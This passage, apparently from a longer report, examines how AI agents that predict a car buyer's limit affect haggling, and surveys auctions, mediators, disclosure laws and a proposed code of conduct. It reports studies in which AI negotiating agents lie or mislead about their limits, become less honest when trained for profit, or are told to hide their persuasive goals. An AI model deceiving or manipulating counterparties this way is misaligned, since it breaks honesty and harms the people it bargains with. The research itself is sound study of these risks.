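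Both sides must trust whoever opens the offers not to show either side the other's offer early. A dealer with a good predictor may readily agree to sealed offers, since they save time and let it keep most of its advantage. Having more traders would help Dana. Aldridge describes a rule that Preston McAfee devised in 1992 for markets with many buyers and sellers. The rule sometimes drops the least valuable of the worthwhile trades and uses the excluded pair's offers to set prices for everyone else. It is strategy-proof and loses at most one trade. An online marketplace with dozens of similar hatchbacks could use it, and dealers might accept it to reach the marketplace's customers.

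### A mediator who sees both limits

Suppose Dana and the dealer each tell a mediator their limit in confidence, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the two. Dana would have a reason to understate her limit, and the dealer to overstate its cost. They would report the same numbers they would have offered in the double auction.

The mediator can remove this temptation by doing the adjusting itself. In the uniform example, it would approve a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and set the price at (v + c + 0.5)/3. Each side then does best by reporting honestly, as long as it knows nothing more about the other. But a seller whose agent already knows that the buyer's value is 0.8 can report a cost of 0.55 instead of 0.2, which raises the price from 0.50 to 0.617, just as in the auction. The mediator can't prevent this by keeping the buyer's report confidential.

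A mediator can stop the agent from learning more. In *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining*, Copic and Ponsati study a mediator who takes proposals from both sides over time and keeps them secret until they are compatible. With such a mediator, Dana could raise her bid in steps without the dealer's agent seeing how fast she raised it.

A mediator can also use exact information more constructively than the parties would. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, two agents who valued two resources differently either negotiated a swap directly or voted on one proposed by a third copy of the same model. The mediator was told to maximise the total gain, and it came close when it knew both sides' exact values. Agents negotiating directly did worse when they knew those values than when they knew only each other's rankings. However, the researchers supplied the true values, so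 the agents had no chance to lie to the mediator. A large total gain can also leave one side with very little.

The mediator's interests also matter. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) studies intermediaries who share one side's interests and can't commit to a rule. A marketplace that earns its income from dealers could be such an intermediary. If it knew Dana's limit, she would have to trust it not to steer the price towards $12,000.

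In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish sugar-beet farmers took part in a national double auction for contracts to supply beets, without having to trust any single party with their bids. Danisco was the country's only processor, and the farmers feared that it would use their bids against them when it renegotiated their contracts. But Danisco would not accept an auction run without it, because some contracts were security for debts that farmers owed it. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes how Danisco, the growers' association and a research project ran the auction together. Each farmer's computer encrypted the bid before sending it, and the three organisations computed the price without any of them seeing a bid. In a survey, 78% of the farmers agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

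The system relied on the three organisations following the procedure and not pooling their secrets. Danisco accepted it because contracts had to be reallocated urgently after the EU cut its support for sugar beets, and a conventional auction could have led to long arguments over who was allowed to see the bids. The dealer has no comparable need to avoid learning Dana's limit.

Secure hardware could do a similar job for a single sale. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes using such hardware to help inventors who want to sell an idea but fear that a buyer will steal it once they explain it. Each side's agent bargains inside a protected part of a processor. If both agents accept, the buyer gets the idea and the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the hardware deletes the session. Dana's agent could then reveal her limit knowing that the dealer would not keep it if the talks failed. But she would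 have to trust the hardware, and the dealer's agent could still use her limit against her during the session unless a fixed rule set the price.

### Final-offer arbitration

In final-offer arbitration, each side names a price and an arbitrator must choose one of the two. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes this way. The rule discourages extreme demands, because the arbitrator is likely to reject them.

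Suppose the arbitrator will choose whichever offer is closer to what they consider a fair price for the hatchback. Neither side knows that figure, but both think it equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $11,000. If Dana offers $10,000 and the dealer asks for $11,000, each wins half the time, and the average price is $10,500. If the dealer asked for $11,400 instead, the dealer would win 30% of the time, and the average would fall to $10,420. Asking for $10,600 would raise the dealer's chance of winning to 70% but give the same $10,420 average. The dealer's best demand is still $11,000 even if Dana offers $10,400, so predicting her offer would not help. It might help a little if the two sides had different beliefs about what the arbitrator considers fair.

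An agent could gain by predicting the arbitrator. If the dealer's agent knew that the arbitrator's figure was $10,500 and that Dana would offer $10,000, it could ask for $10,999 and be sure to win. An agent with records of the arbitrator's earlier decisions would have an advantage over someone who appears before the arbitrator only once. Both sides must also trust the arbitrator to judge from evidence such as recent sales of similar cars. If the arbitrator took Dana's budget into account, the agent's estimate of her limit would become valuable again.

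Under binding arbitration, both sides also give up the right to refuse a deal, which is one of the conditions in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. That would not hurt Dana here, but a buyer with a limit of $10,500 could have to pay $11,000. Players and clubs may accept this risk because they already depend on each other and a long dispute would hurt both, but a dealer and a stranger don't depend on each other. The rule would suit a manufacturer and a regular supplier who have to agree on next year's price better than it would suit someone buying one car.

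### One price for all customers

A seller that charges everyone the same price can't use an estimate of Dana's limit to charge her more, but it can still use predictions about its customers as a group to choose that price. In the uniform example, a seller with a cost of 0.2 would set a price of 0.60 instead of the neutral 0.50. On average, prices chosen by sellers achieve 75% of the possible gain, the same as the neutral price, but the seller gets two-thirds of the gain achieved instead of half.

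The agent could also shift its bargaining to other parts of the deal. If the hatchback costs everyone $10,900, the agent might offer Dana less for her old car, charge her more interest or push an expensive warranty. The rule therefore has to cover the whole deal, or at least require a standard price for each part. Individual discounts would also bring back personalised prices.

Charging every customer the same price requires less trust than the other rules, because customers can compare what they paid. A seller might adopt this rule to avoid haggling and to attract people who dislike it. A public promise not to bargain also strengthens the seller's position, since the seller can't give one customer a discount without breaking its word to the rest. But a seller that predicts well gives up profit, as ZipRecruiter would have by keeping a single price. Some buyers would lose too, because the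 common price is higher than their personalised price would have been, or more than they can afford.

### Limits on the data an agent may use

A milder rule would let the agent bargain but restrict the information it can use. The rule might allow facts about the car and the local market, but not Dana's loan application, her browsing history or the time she takes to reply. The agent could still learn from her offers and guess forbidden facts from permitted ones, such as her income from her postcode.

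Limiting a seller's data doesn't reliably get buyers better prices, since a rough estimate of what a buyer would pay can benefit both sides. Limiting the price may work better. A cap on ZipRecruiter's personalised prices removed most of the buyers' estimated loss and still left the firm more than 40% of its extra profit.

Dana can't see which data went into an offer, so she would have to trust the dealer or an inspector with access to its systems. Keeping the data from the dealer avoids this problem. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes agents that run on the user's own device and use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else. Dana's agent could prove that she has enough money for a $10,500 offer without revealing that she has $12,000. The dealer could still make inferences about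 her from earlier customers who bargained as she does.

A dealer might accept limits on customer data because the data costs money to store and protect, or because customers who feel watched go elsewhere. If the dealer's predictions are worth hundreds of dollars a sale, those reasons may not be enough. The limits would then have to come from a law or from a marketplace that dealers can't afford to leave.

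## What disclosure can and cannot do

A disclosure rule would let the dealer predict Dana's behaviour but require it to tell her something about how it does so. The dealer could tell her that she is bargaining with an AI, that the AI works for the dealer, that it predicts her behaviour, which data it uses, what it has predicted, and what rule turns the prediction into an offer. The later items would help her more, and the dealer would be more reluctant to reveal them.

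### That the counterpart is an AI

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, who were randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

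These customers had learned nothing new about the offer. They were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than a person, although it was just as competent. The disclosure may have prevented some bad purchases, but it probably prevented some good ones too. It reduced sales less when it came later in the call, or when the customer had used AI before.

By 2026, the same disclosure could make no difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98–99% of participants knew they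 were talking to an AI even without it, so the label gave them almost no new information.

The two experiments are not directly comparable, because one measured purchases after a phone call and the other opinions after a written chat. Still, growing familiarity with AI would explain the difference, and Luo and colleagues had already found that experience with AI weakened the effect.

Some people still don't realise they are dealing with a machine, as Giacomelli didn't when Quinn offered to buy his BMW. If Dana knows, she can stop hoping the agent will get tired or feel sorry for her, and she can ask for a human manager. She may also bargain less firmly, as people tend to with computers.

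### Whom it serves and what its instructions are

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label together with the chatbot's instructions. These participants could read which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that its developers had told it to hide this goal. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave early. Everyone in the group saw the full disclosure, so the experiment can't show which part of it mattered.

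A warning had less effect in a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books in a large catalogue for promotion, and 2,012 participants each chose an e-book from it. Of those who used an ordinary search engine that listed promoted books near the top, 22.4% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

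Telling people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", lowered this share by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%. The drop could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of about 12 points. Participants' average score for identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to only 35.1%, even though the labels were on the screen.

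The results may differ partly because the quoted instructions described how the chatbot would persuade people, while the "Sponsored" label did not. The shoppers may also have had little reason to resist, because a promoted book cost them nothing extra and might have been just as good. Dana would have more reason to resist, since she would be paying a higher price.

Dana already knows that a dealer's agent wants a high price, so telling her that it works for the dealer would add little. She would learn more from seeing its instructions, such as "hold firm if the customer seems rushed". If the agent appeared on a marketplace as a friendly shopping assistant, knowing that dealers paid for it could also change how much she trusted its advice.

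### That it predicts, and from which data

If Dana knows that the agent is predicting her, she can defend herself, for example by answering at a fixed time each day or getting a quote from another dealer. But she might also give up more than she needs to, as some people did in the "Box B" experiment when they thought an AI had predicted them. Neither that experiment nor the ones on labels and instructions involved haggling, so they can't show whether knowing this would get her a better price.

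Knowing which data the agent uses helps customers most when they can change it. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest were paying less than people in San Francisco for the same New York hotel rooms. A San Francisco customer who knew this could also change their browser's location. New York's City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app raised prices for people whose phone batteries were low, and riders who knew that could charge their phones before booking.

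Dana could choose not to tell the dealer her income, but she can't change her postcode or what thousands of earlier buyers did. A bare list of data sources also wouldn't tell her whether each one raised or lowered her price. The dealer could measure the effect of her loan application, for example, by running the agent with and without it, and then tell her the difference. If she learned that the application had raised the offer by $400, she would have something specific to object to.

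### The estimate and the rule

Suppose the dealer's agent tells Dana it estimates a 60% chance that she would accept $11,400 and a 90% chance that she would accept $10,800. If these estimates are too high, she can show the agent a rival quote. The agent has little reason to believe her if she merely says they are wrong, because every buyer would say that.

The estimate alone doesn't reveal how low the dealer would go, but together with the rule it can. If Dana also knows that the agent chose between the two prices by the offer rule, its offer of $10,800 tells her something about the dealer's cost c. The lower price is the better choice only if

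0.9 × (10,800 − c) > 0.6 × (11,400 − c),

which means that c is below $9,600. She can therefore bid $9,700, knowing that the dealer would still gain from the sale.

A dealer has good reason to avoid this. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, shows how much a bargainer can lose by revealing a limit. A careful rule-based agent averaged a surplus of 0.70, on a scale where 0 means a deal at its own limit. When the researchers added one sentence stating that limit and changed nothing else, every agreement was exactly at the limit. Human counterparts might not have pressed so hard, but the result also gives Dana reason not to reveal her own limit in exchange for the dealer's information.

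Customers could also take advantage of a published rule. If the agent gave $300 off to anyone who waited overnight before answering, everybody would wait. The agent could then learn nothing from a slow reply about what a customer was willing to pay, and the dealer would probably drop the discount.

### When everyone sees more

Full disclosure on both sides can reduce the total gain as well as change who gets it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten language models in three kinds of market. In each market, copies of one model traded with each other, and the researchers varied only what each agent knew about the others.

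In the resource-trading game, two agents held different amounts of two resources and could send up to eight messages to agree on a swap. They knew either how the other agent ranked the resources or exactly what each unit was worth to it. In the double auctions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did much worse with exact figures. The table gives other results from both markets as shares of the largest possible total gain.

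| Market and model | Agents saw rankings | Agents saw exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trading, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trading, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 could find nearly all the worthwhile swaps from rankings alone, so exact values could help them find few others. Exact values did help an agent see how much more it could demand. In markets that gave the second agent more room to raise its demands, GPT-6 Sol's agents with exact values made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised their own gain but lowered the total, compared with 0.63 with rankings. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell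 by 22.5 points.

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 missed many good swaps when they saw only rankings, and exact values helped them find more. Exact values also became more useful as trades became more complicated. With ten resources instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-6 Sol did about equally well with both.

The third market was closest to Dana's purchase, with one buyer and one seller haggling over a price. Any deal there produces the same total gain, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the two sides divided it, using a scaled version of the product in Nash's solution:

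score = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. For the hatchback, a price of $11,900 would score 0.13. The less detailed disclosure in this game told the agents only whether a deal could benefit both of them.

When the agents could exchange six messages, exact figures raised the average score for seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, from 0.71 to 0.83. They lowered it for the other three. Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. Grok's sellers got 98.7% of it when they went first and 17.4% when the buyer did.

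Requiring both sides to reveal their limits would therefore not reliably give Dana half the gain. The result could depend on which model the dealer uses and who makes the first offer. Sharing less detailed information might be safer. If Dana told the agent that she cares more about the warranty than the delivery date, the agent could improve the package without learning how much she would pay. However, these markets had no human traders. The researchers also supplied the true figures, whereas Dana or the dealer might lie.

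### Proving the data or proving the rule

Dana can rely on a disclosure only if it is true. An attestation is checkable evidence of what data an agent used or what rule it followed, such as an auditor's report or a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the offer. Xie uses a model of pricing agents and buying agents, published in July 2026, to explain why it matters whether a seller proves the data used or the rule followed.

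Suppose the buyer of the old lamp also has an agent, and both agents follow the rule that the buyer should keep half of what the lamp is worth to him. The shop's agent estimates that it is worth $90 to him, so it asks for $45. The buyer's agent estimates $80, so it refuses to pay more than $40. The sale fails even though the lamp costs the shop nothing and both agents follow the same rule.

In general, the seller's agent leaves the buyer a share η of its own estimate, m_S, and the buyer's agent insists on a share σ of its estimate, m_B. They can trade only if

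(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B.

When the two shares are equal, a sale succeeds only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. If each side is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all sales fail. The shop could prevent this failure by leaving the buyer a larger share. If it left the buyer 60%, it would ask for $36 and the buyer's agent would accept.

An attestation of the rule would prove that the shop's agent halved its estimate, which can protect the buyer from a seller that breaks its promise. It would not save the sale, because the buyer's agent would still think $45 was too much. An attestation of the data might save it. If the buyer's agent concluded from the shop's records that the lamp was worth $90 to the buyer, it would accept $45. Evidence about the data can therefore get the seller a higher price.

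Sellers may therefore provide the wrong amount of evidence. In Xie's model, a seller can invest too little in evidence because it ignores what the buyer saves by not having to investigate. It can also invest too much in evidence that mainly justifies a higher price.

A seller can profit from proving that it restrains its agent. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who can't check the seller's rule tells its agent to insist on at least 25% of the value, and the seller lets its own agent charge whatever earns most. Once the seller can prove that it follows a restrained rule, it adopts one, and the buyer lowers its minimum to 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would.

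No attestation can show that a rule is fair. For example, the dealer could prove that its agent always charges 97% of a buyer's estimated limit. Dana would also need an agent or an auditor to check the technical proof for her.

### The law in December 2026

Several laws now require disclosure of AI or personalised prices, and some ban certain personalised prices. Lawmakers mostly wrote them with shop prices and chatbots in mind, so the laws' effect on haggling is often uncertain.

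| Rule | Main requirement | Would it reach Dana's price? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure law | Notice that an algorithm used personal data to set the price | Probably, if she lived in New York |
| New York's pending bill | No prices based on personal data, apart from listed discounts | Possibly, if it became law |
| Connecticut | Limits on personalised prices for physical goods | Apparently, if she lived there |
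| Maryland and New Jersey | Limits on personalised food or grocery prices | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that a person is dealing with an AI | It covers the conversation, not the price |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No seriously harmful manipulation | Only in an extreme case |
| EU consumer law | Notice that automated decision-making personalised the price | Only if she bought the car at a distance |

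New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). A seller that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must print "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside the price. The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice* reports that a federal court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law, finding the required notice "plainly factual".

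*Section 349-A* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the notice with every "offer" and in the same medium, which suggests that a price sent by text message would need one too. A dealer might argue that sending an offer privately to one person does not "publish" it. A dealer that also arranges loans might claim the exception for financial institutions. The attorney general must first order a seller to stop, and can then ask a court for a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

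Under this law, personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. That probably includes Dana's own bids. An agent that used only her last bid would then have to send the same notice as one that had studied her loan application, so she could not tell from the notice which kind of agent she faced.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on 4 June 2026 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*, 2026). The governor had not signed it by mid-November, and a business group was still urging a veto on 1 December (Bolt, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*, 2026).

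One amended version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would replace the notice with a ban on using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods. Sellers could still give discounts to groups such as veterans, loyalty-scheme members or earlier customers, but would have to give the same discount to everyone who met the published conditions, so a discount that Dana haggled for would not qualify. Taken literally, this could stop an AI agent from haggling with consumers at all, because its concessions depend on what each person writes. A used-car dealer might reply that each car is unique, so no two customers are buying the same goods.

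Three other states, Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut, passed laws on pricing with personal data in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026). Maryland's law covers food retailers and delivery companies (Venable, *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation*, 2026), and New Jersey's concerns groceries. Connecticut's is broader, covering shops that sell physical goods to consumers. According to the trade group ICSC, a seller there must disclose that personal data influenced an online price if it used the data for something other than an online discount. California's new restrictions concern competitors' data instead of customers' (Greenberg Traurig, *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*).

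Cities have also begun to act. Seattle banned the practice in October 2026, and New York's City Council approved a ban in November by 44 votes to 5. In October, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (Eduverse, *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The article also covers emotion recognition, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* notes, so a dealer would have to tell Dana if its agent read her emotions from her face on camera, but not if the agent estimated her limit from her messages.

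Article 5 goes beyond disclosure and bans some uses of AI. An AI system may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if this materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Charging a calm buyer nearly her limit would not violate this rule. Inventing a rival buyer is deceptive, but the dealer could argue that paying a few hundred dollars too much is not significant harm. Pushing someone already in debt into a ruinous car loan would be a clearer violation.

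Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) confirms that the AI Act leaves EU consumer-protection law in force. Since 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required sellers to tell consumers, before a distance contract binds them, if automated decision-making personalised the price. This rule comes closest to covering an offer negotiated by an AI, but it depends on where the buyer signs. If Dana agreed a price by text and completed the purchase online, the dealer would have to tell her, but not if she signed at the showroom, because that would not be a distance contract.

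New York's disclosure law and the EU's duty to disclose personalised pricing also protect only consumers, so a purchasing manager who haggles with a supplier's agent would get neither notice.

### If nobody reads the notice

The experiments suggest that notices can fail even when people read them, so the common objection that people ignore them covers only part of the problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants remembered the AI label, but it made no difference to them. Many of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers did not connect the "Sponsored" labels in front of them with what the chatbot was doing.

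A notice can work even if few customers read it, because other people and programs can read it too. Dana's own agent could check every offer and ask for a price set without her data. A journalist could compare what different customers received, and one consumer's complaint can prompt New York's attorney general to investigate.

Sellers may also behave better when others can see what they do. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A dealer that had to publish the instruction "hold firm if the customer seems rushed" might delete it before any customer saw it. Disclosure works this way only if an inspector can check that the agent follows the published instructions.

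Repetition is a harder problem. If all eight of the agent's messages to Dana carried the same sentence about her personal data, she would probably stop noticing it by the third. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their more informative disclosure could lose its effect as people got used to it. A notice that appeared only when her data had raised the price would be rarer and more useful, especially if it gave the price she could get if her data weren't used. But the dealer could inflate that price, so someone would have to check that other customers actually pay it.

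## Standards of conduct for a negotiating agent

A notice leaves Dana to protect herself, whereas a standard of conduct limits what the dealer's agent may do to her whether or not she reads the notice. The agent works for the dealer, so telling Dana that the dealer would sell the hatchback for $9,000 would be a betrayal, but telling her that another buyer was coming at five when nobody was would cheat her. A standard has to specify what the agent may do between those two extremes.

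### How lawyers handle divided duties

Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients and some fair dealing to the other side. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most US states have adopted in some form, addresses this by restricting what lawyers say, whatever price they reach. Under Missouri's version, in the state Supreme Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A lawyer also may not stay silent about a material fact if that would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality requires it.

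The rule "permits a degree of guile", as Todd writes in an ethics column for lawyers in Washington, D.C. According to the official comment on the rule, lawyers generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, although a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. The comment also makes an exception for haggling, because under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not material facts. A lawyer whose client would take $50,000 can therefore usually say that the client wants at least $80,000, but can't invent a witness.

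Lawyers disagree about how much a negotiator may misstate. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" in the American Bar Association's guidance and argues that the association's ethics committee has treated a client's real bottom line as material. Minnesota Courts' *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* omit the word "material" and forbid any knowingly false statement of fact.

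The exception that lets negotiators misstate their limits suits two lawyers better than it suits Dana and an agent. Both lawyers know that "my client won't go lower" may be a bluff, but an occasional buyer may believe it. The exception also assumes that both sides can bluff. An agent that predicts Dana accurately can see through her bluffs, but she has no similar way to check what it tells her.

### Anthropic's search for negotiation norms

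In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. According to 凤凰网科技, the company was working on "negotiation norms" for models that bargain with each other on behalf of people with conflicting aims. It was considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to keep an agent sceptical of other agents without making it too suspicious. It had also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) likens this document to a power of attorney. The details came from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

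Checking in takes up the user's time and can also reveal information to the other side. If an agent answers most offers at once but pauses to consult its user about one, the other side may guess that the offer is close to the user's limit.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, already covers some of these standards. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It may treat another agent with suspicion if that agent acts in bad faith, and it should treat instructions in the other agent's messages as information, not commands.

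Dana's case fits these roles less neatly. Anthropic calls a business that deploys Claude an operator and a person who types to Claude a user, and wants Claude to help both. If the dealer's agent ran on Claude, Dana might count as a user even though the agent was bargaining against her.

### How honestly current models bargain

*Used Car Salesbots?*, a May 2026 study, found that knowing the other side's limit made AI agents worse bargainers. It also measured their honesty. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested two Claude models, two GPT models and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each bargained 320 times against a copy of itself. The researchers varied whether both agents, only the seller, only the buyer or neither knew the other's limit. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade lying.

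GPT-5.2 was then given both agents' real limits and scored honesty from 0 to 4 in the conversations where at least one agent didn't know the other's limit. An outright lie about the agent's own limit scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim 1, and withholding information 2. Higher scores meant that the agent was open about its limit. When only one agent knew both limits, its average score varied by model and role from 1.01 to 1.26, close to the score for a misleading but technically true claim.

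In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, the seller, Claude Opus 4.7, would have accepted as little as $1.32, and the buyer would have paid up to $2.64. The seller wrote that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time", and later wrote, "I can't go below $2.30". They settled at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. Under the comment on Rule 4.1, a lawyer could probably have made the statement about $2.30. The statement about flour and time is riskier because it concerns the seller's costs rather than the price the seller would accept.

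Estimates of how often the agents lied vary with the judge. In a sample of 640 negotiations, sellers got the lowest honesty score 3% of the time from GPT-5.2, 13% from GLM 5.2 and 25% from Claude Fable 5. One of the researchers also scored 20 conversations by hand, most of them chosen because the AI judges disagreed. The researcher was stricter than all three and agreed most often with Claude Fable 5, so the 3% figure is probably too low.

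The judges also scored how readily agents believed each other, on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 4 meant trusting them completely. GPT-5.2 scored agents that didn't know the other side's limit at 2.25 to 2.69, or slightly too trusting. But GLM 5.2 scored several models' buyers just below 2, so the evidence that buyers are gullible is weak.

Misleading messages did not seem to help sellers who knew the buyer's limit. When GPT-5.2 sellers had this information, the average price was below the midpoint by 18% of the surplus. They did better when the researchers removed both sides' messages and left only the offers, which brought the average price to 10% of the surplus below the midpoint.

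Training for profit reduced honesty. Qwen3-8B, the small model that the researchers trained as a seller, began with an honesty score of around 2. The score fell by 0.44 with one training method and 0.72 with the other, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. A model trained as a buyer also became less honest, so Dana's agent could develop the same fault. The trained sellers also raised prices on goods worth up to $10,000. However, the study trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

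The trained models' messages could look harmless. In a sale of salt, a seller that could accept as little as $4.52 wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. The buyer's agent paid $6.50, which was above its limit of $6.17. Such messages may have helped close deals. Without messages, one trained seller that knew the buyer's limit still got high prices, but it closed only 30% of its negotiations, compared with 76% with messages.

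### Five rules and six cases

A code of conduct for the dealer's agent could have five rules:

- do not lie
- do not deny being an AI or predicting the customer
- do not act on predicted distress or confusion
- do not exceed the mandate, meaning the authority that the dealer has given
- keep a record that an outsider can audit

The table applies them to things the agent might do to Dana.

| What the agent does | Rule it breaks | What a record would show |
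|---|---|---|
| Writes that the dealer can't go below $11,500 | No lying, if the rule covers limits | The dealer's real limit of $9,000 |
| Invents a buyer who is coming at five | No lying | No such buyer in the sales system |
| Denies that it has estimated her budget | No denying prediction | The estimate |
| Asks for $12,300 because she is exhausted | No acting on distress | A price that rose as she tired |
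| Adds a $600 warranty without permission | No exceeding the mandate | The terms the dealer approved |
| Asks a calm Dana for $11,900 and says nothing false | None | The estimate and the price |

The agent in the last case follows every rule. Dana can still end up with 3% of the surplus, because a code like this governs how the agent behaves, not how the surplus is divided.

### Do not lie

Dana can't check whether another buyer exists. If sellers' agents lied freely, she would have to ignore everything they wrote, including useful facts such as the hatchback's new brakes. Honest dealers would then find it harder to sell good cars.

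Lying can increase the dealer's profit, though. In the earlier example, the agent's best price was $10,800, with an expected profit of $1,620. Suppose that inventing another buyer raised the chance that Dana would accept $11,400 from 60% to 75%. The expected profit would rise to $2,400 × 0.75 = $1,800, so honesty would cost the dealer $180 per customer. An auditor could catch this lie by looking for the other buyer in the dealer's records.

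Forbidding false statements about limits should cost less. The agent could still refuse to discuss how low the dealer would go, and it could truthfully say "my price today is $11,500." Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that most of the difference between informed and uninformed agents came from their offers rather than their messages.

A more serious problem is that an agent can mislead without lying, as the salt seller did when it talked about a fair price. It could also send only the true messages that served its plan, as Cicero's filters did in Diplomacy. The rule could cover misleading half-truths, as the comment on Rule 4.1 does, but people and AI judges would often disagree about which messages were misleading.

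The word "knowingly" also creates a loophole. A dealer could give the agent a false list of interested buyers, and the agent would repeat it with nothing in its records to show that it was false. The rule should therefore hold the dealer responsible for what anyone in the business knew.

### Do not deny being an AI or predicting

This rule requires less than the legal duties to disclose, because it applies only when Dana asks. She needs a truthful answer to decide how to bargain.

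Disclosing that its agent is an AI probably loses a dealer fewer sales now that people are used to chatbots. Disclosing that the agent predicts customers' behavior may lose more, since a customer may then go to another dealer for a quote. Breaches of these disclosure standards are easy to find, because an inspector posing as a customer can ask the same question a hundred times in different words.

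But the agent might give a false answer without lying. If separate software estimates Dana's limit and passes only a price to the language model that writes the messages, the model may tell her that it has no information about her budget. To prevent this, the developer would have to tell the model what the rest of the system does.

An agent could also reply, "I can't discuss how we set prices." That isn't a denial, and banning it would turn the rule into a duty to disclose. But if most agents answered openly, a refusal would give Dana a reason to be careful.

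### Do not act on predicted distress or confusion

If Dana agrees to $12,300 only because she is exhausted, the agent has profited from a vulnerability rather than from the car's value to her. Following the rule would cost the dealer $300. Dana can lose more if she is confused. Suppose she writes that she is glad the hatchback has all-wheel drive, which it doesn't, and that without it the car is worth only $11,000 to her. If she paid $11,600, she would lose $600. A lawyer would generally have no duty to correct her, but this rule would require the agent to do so.

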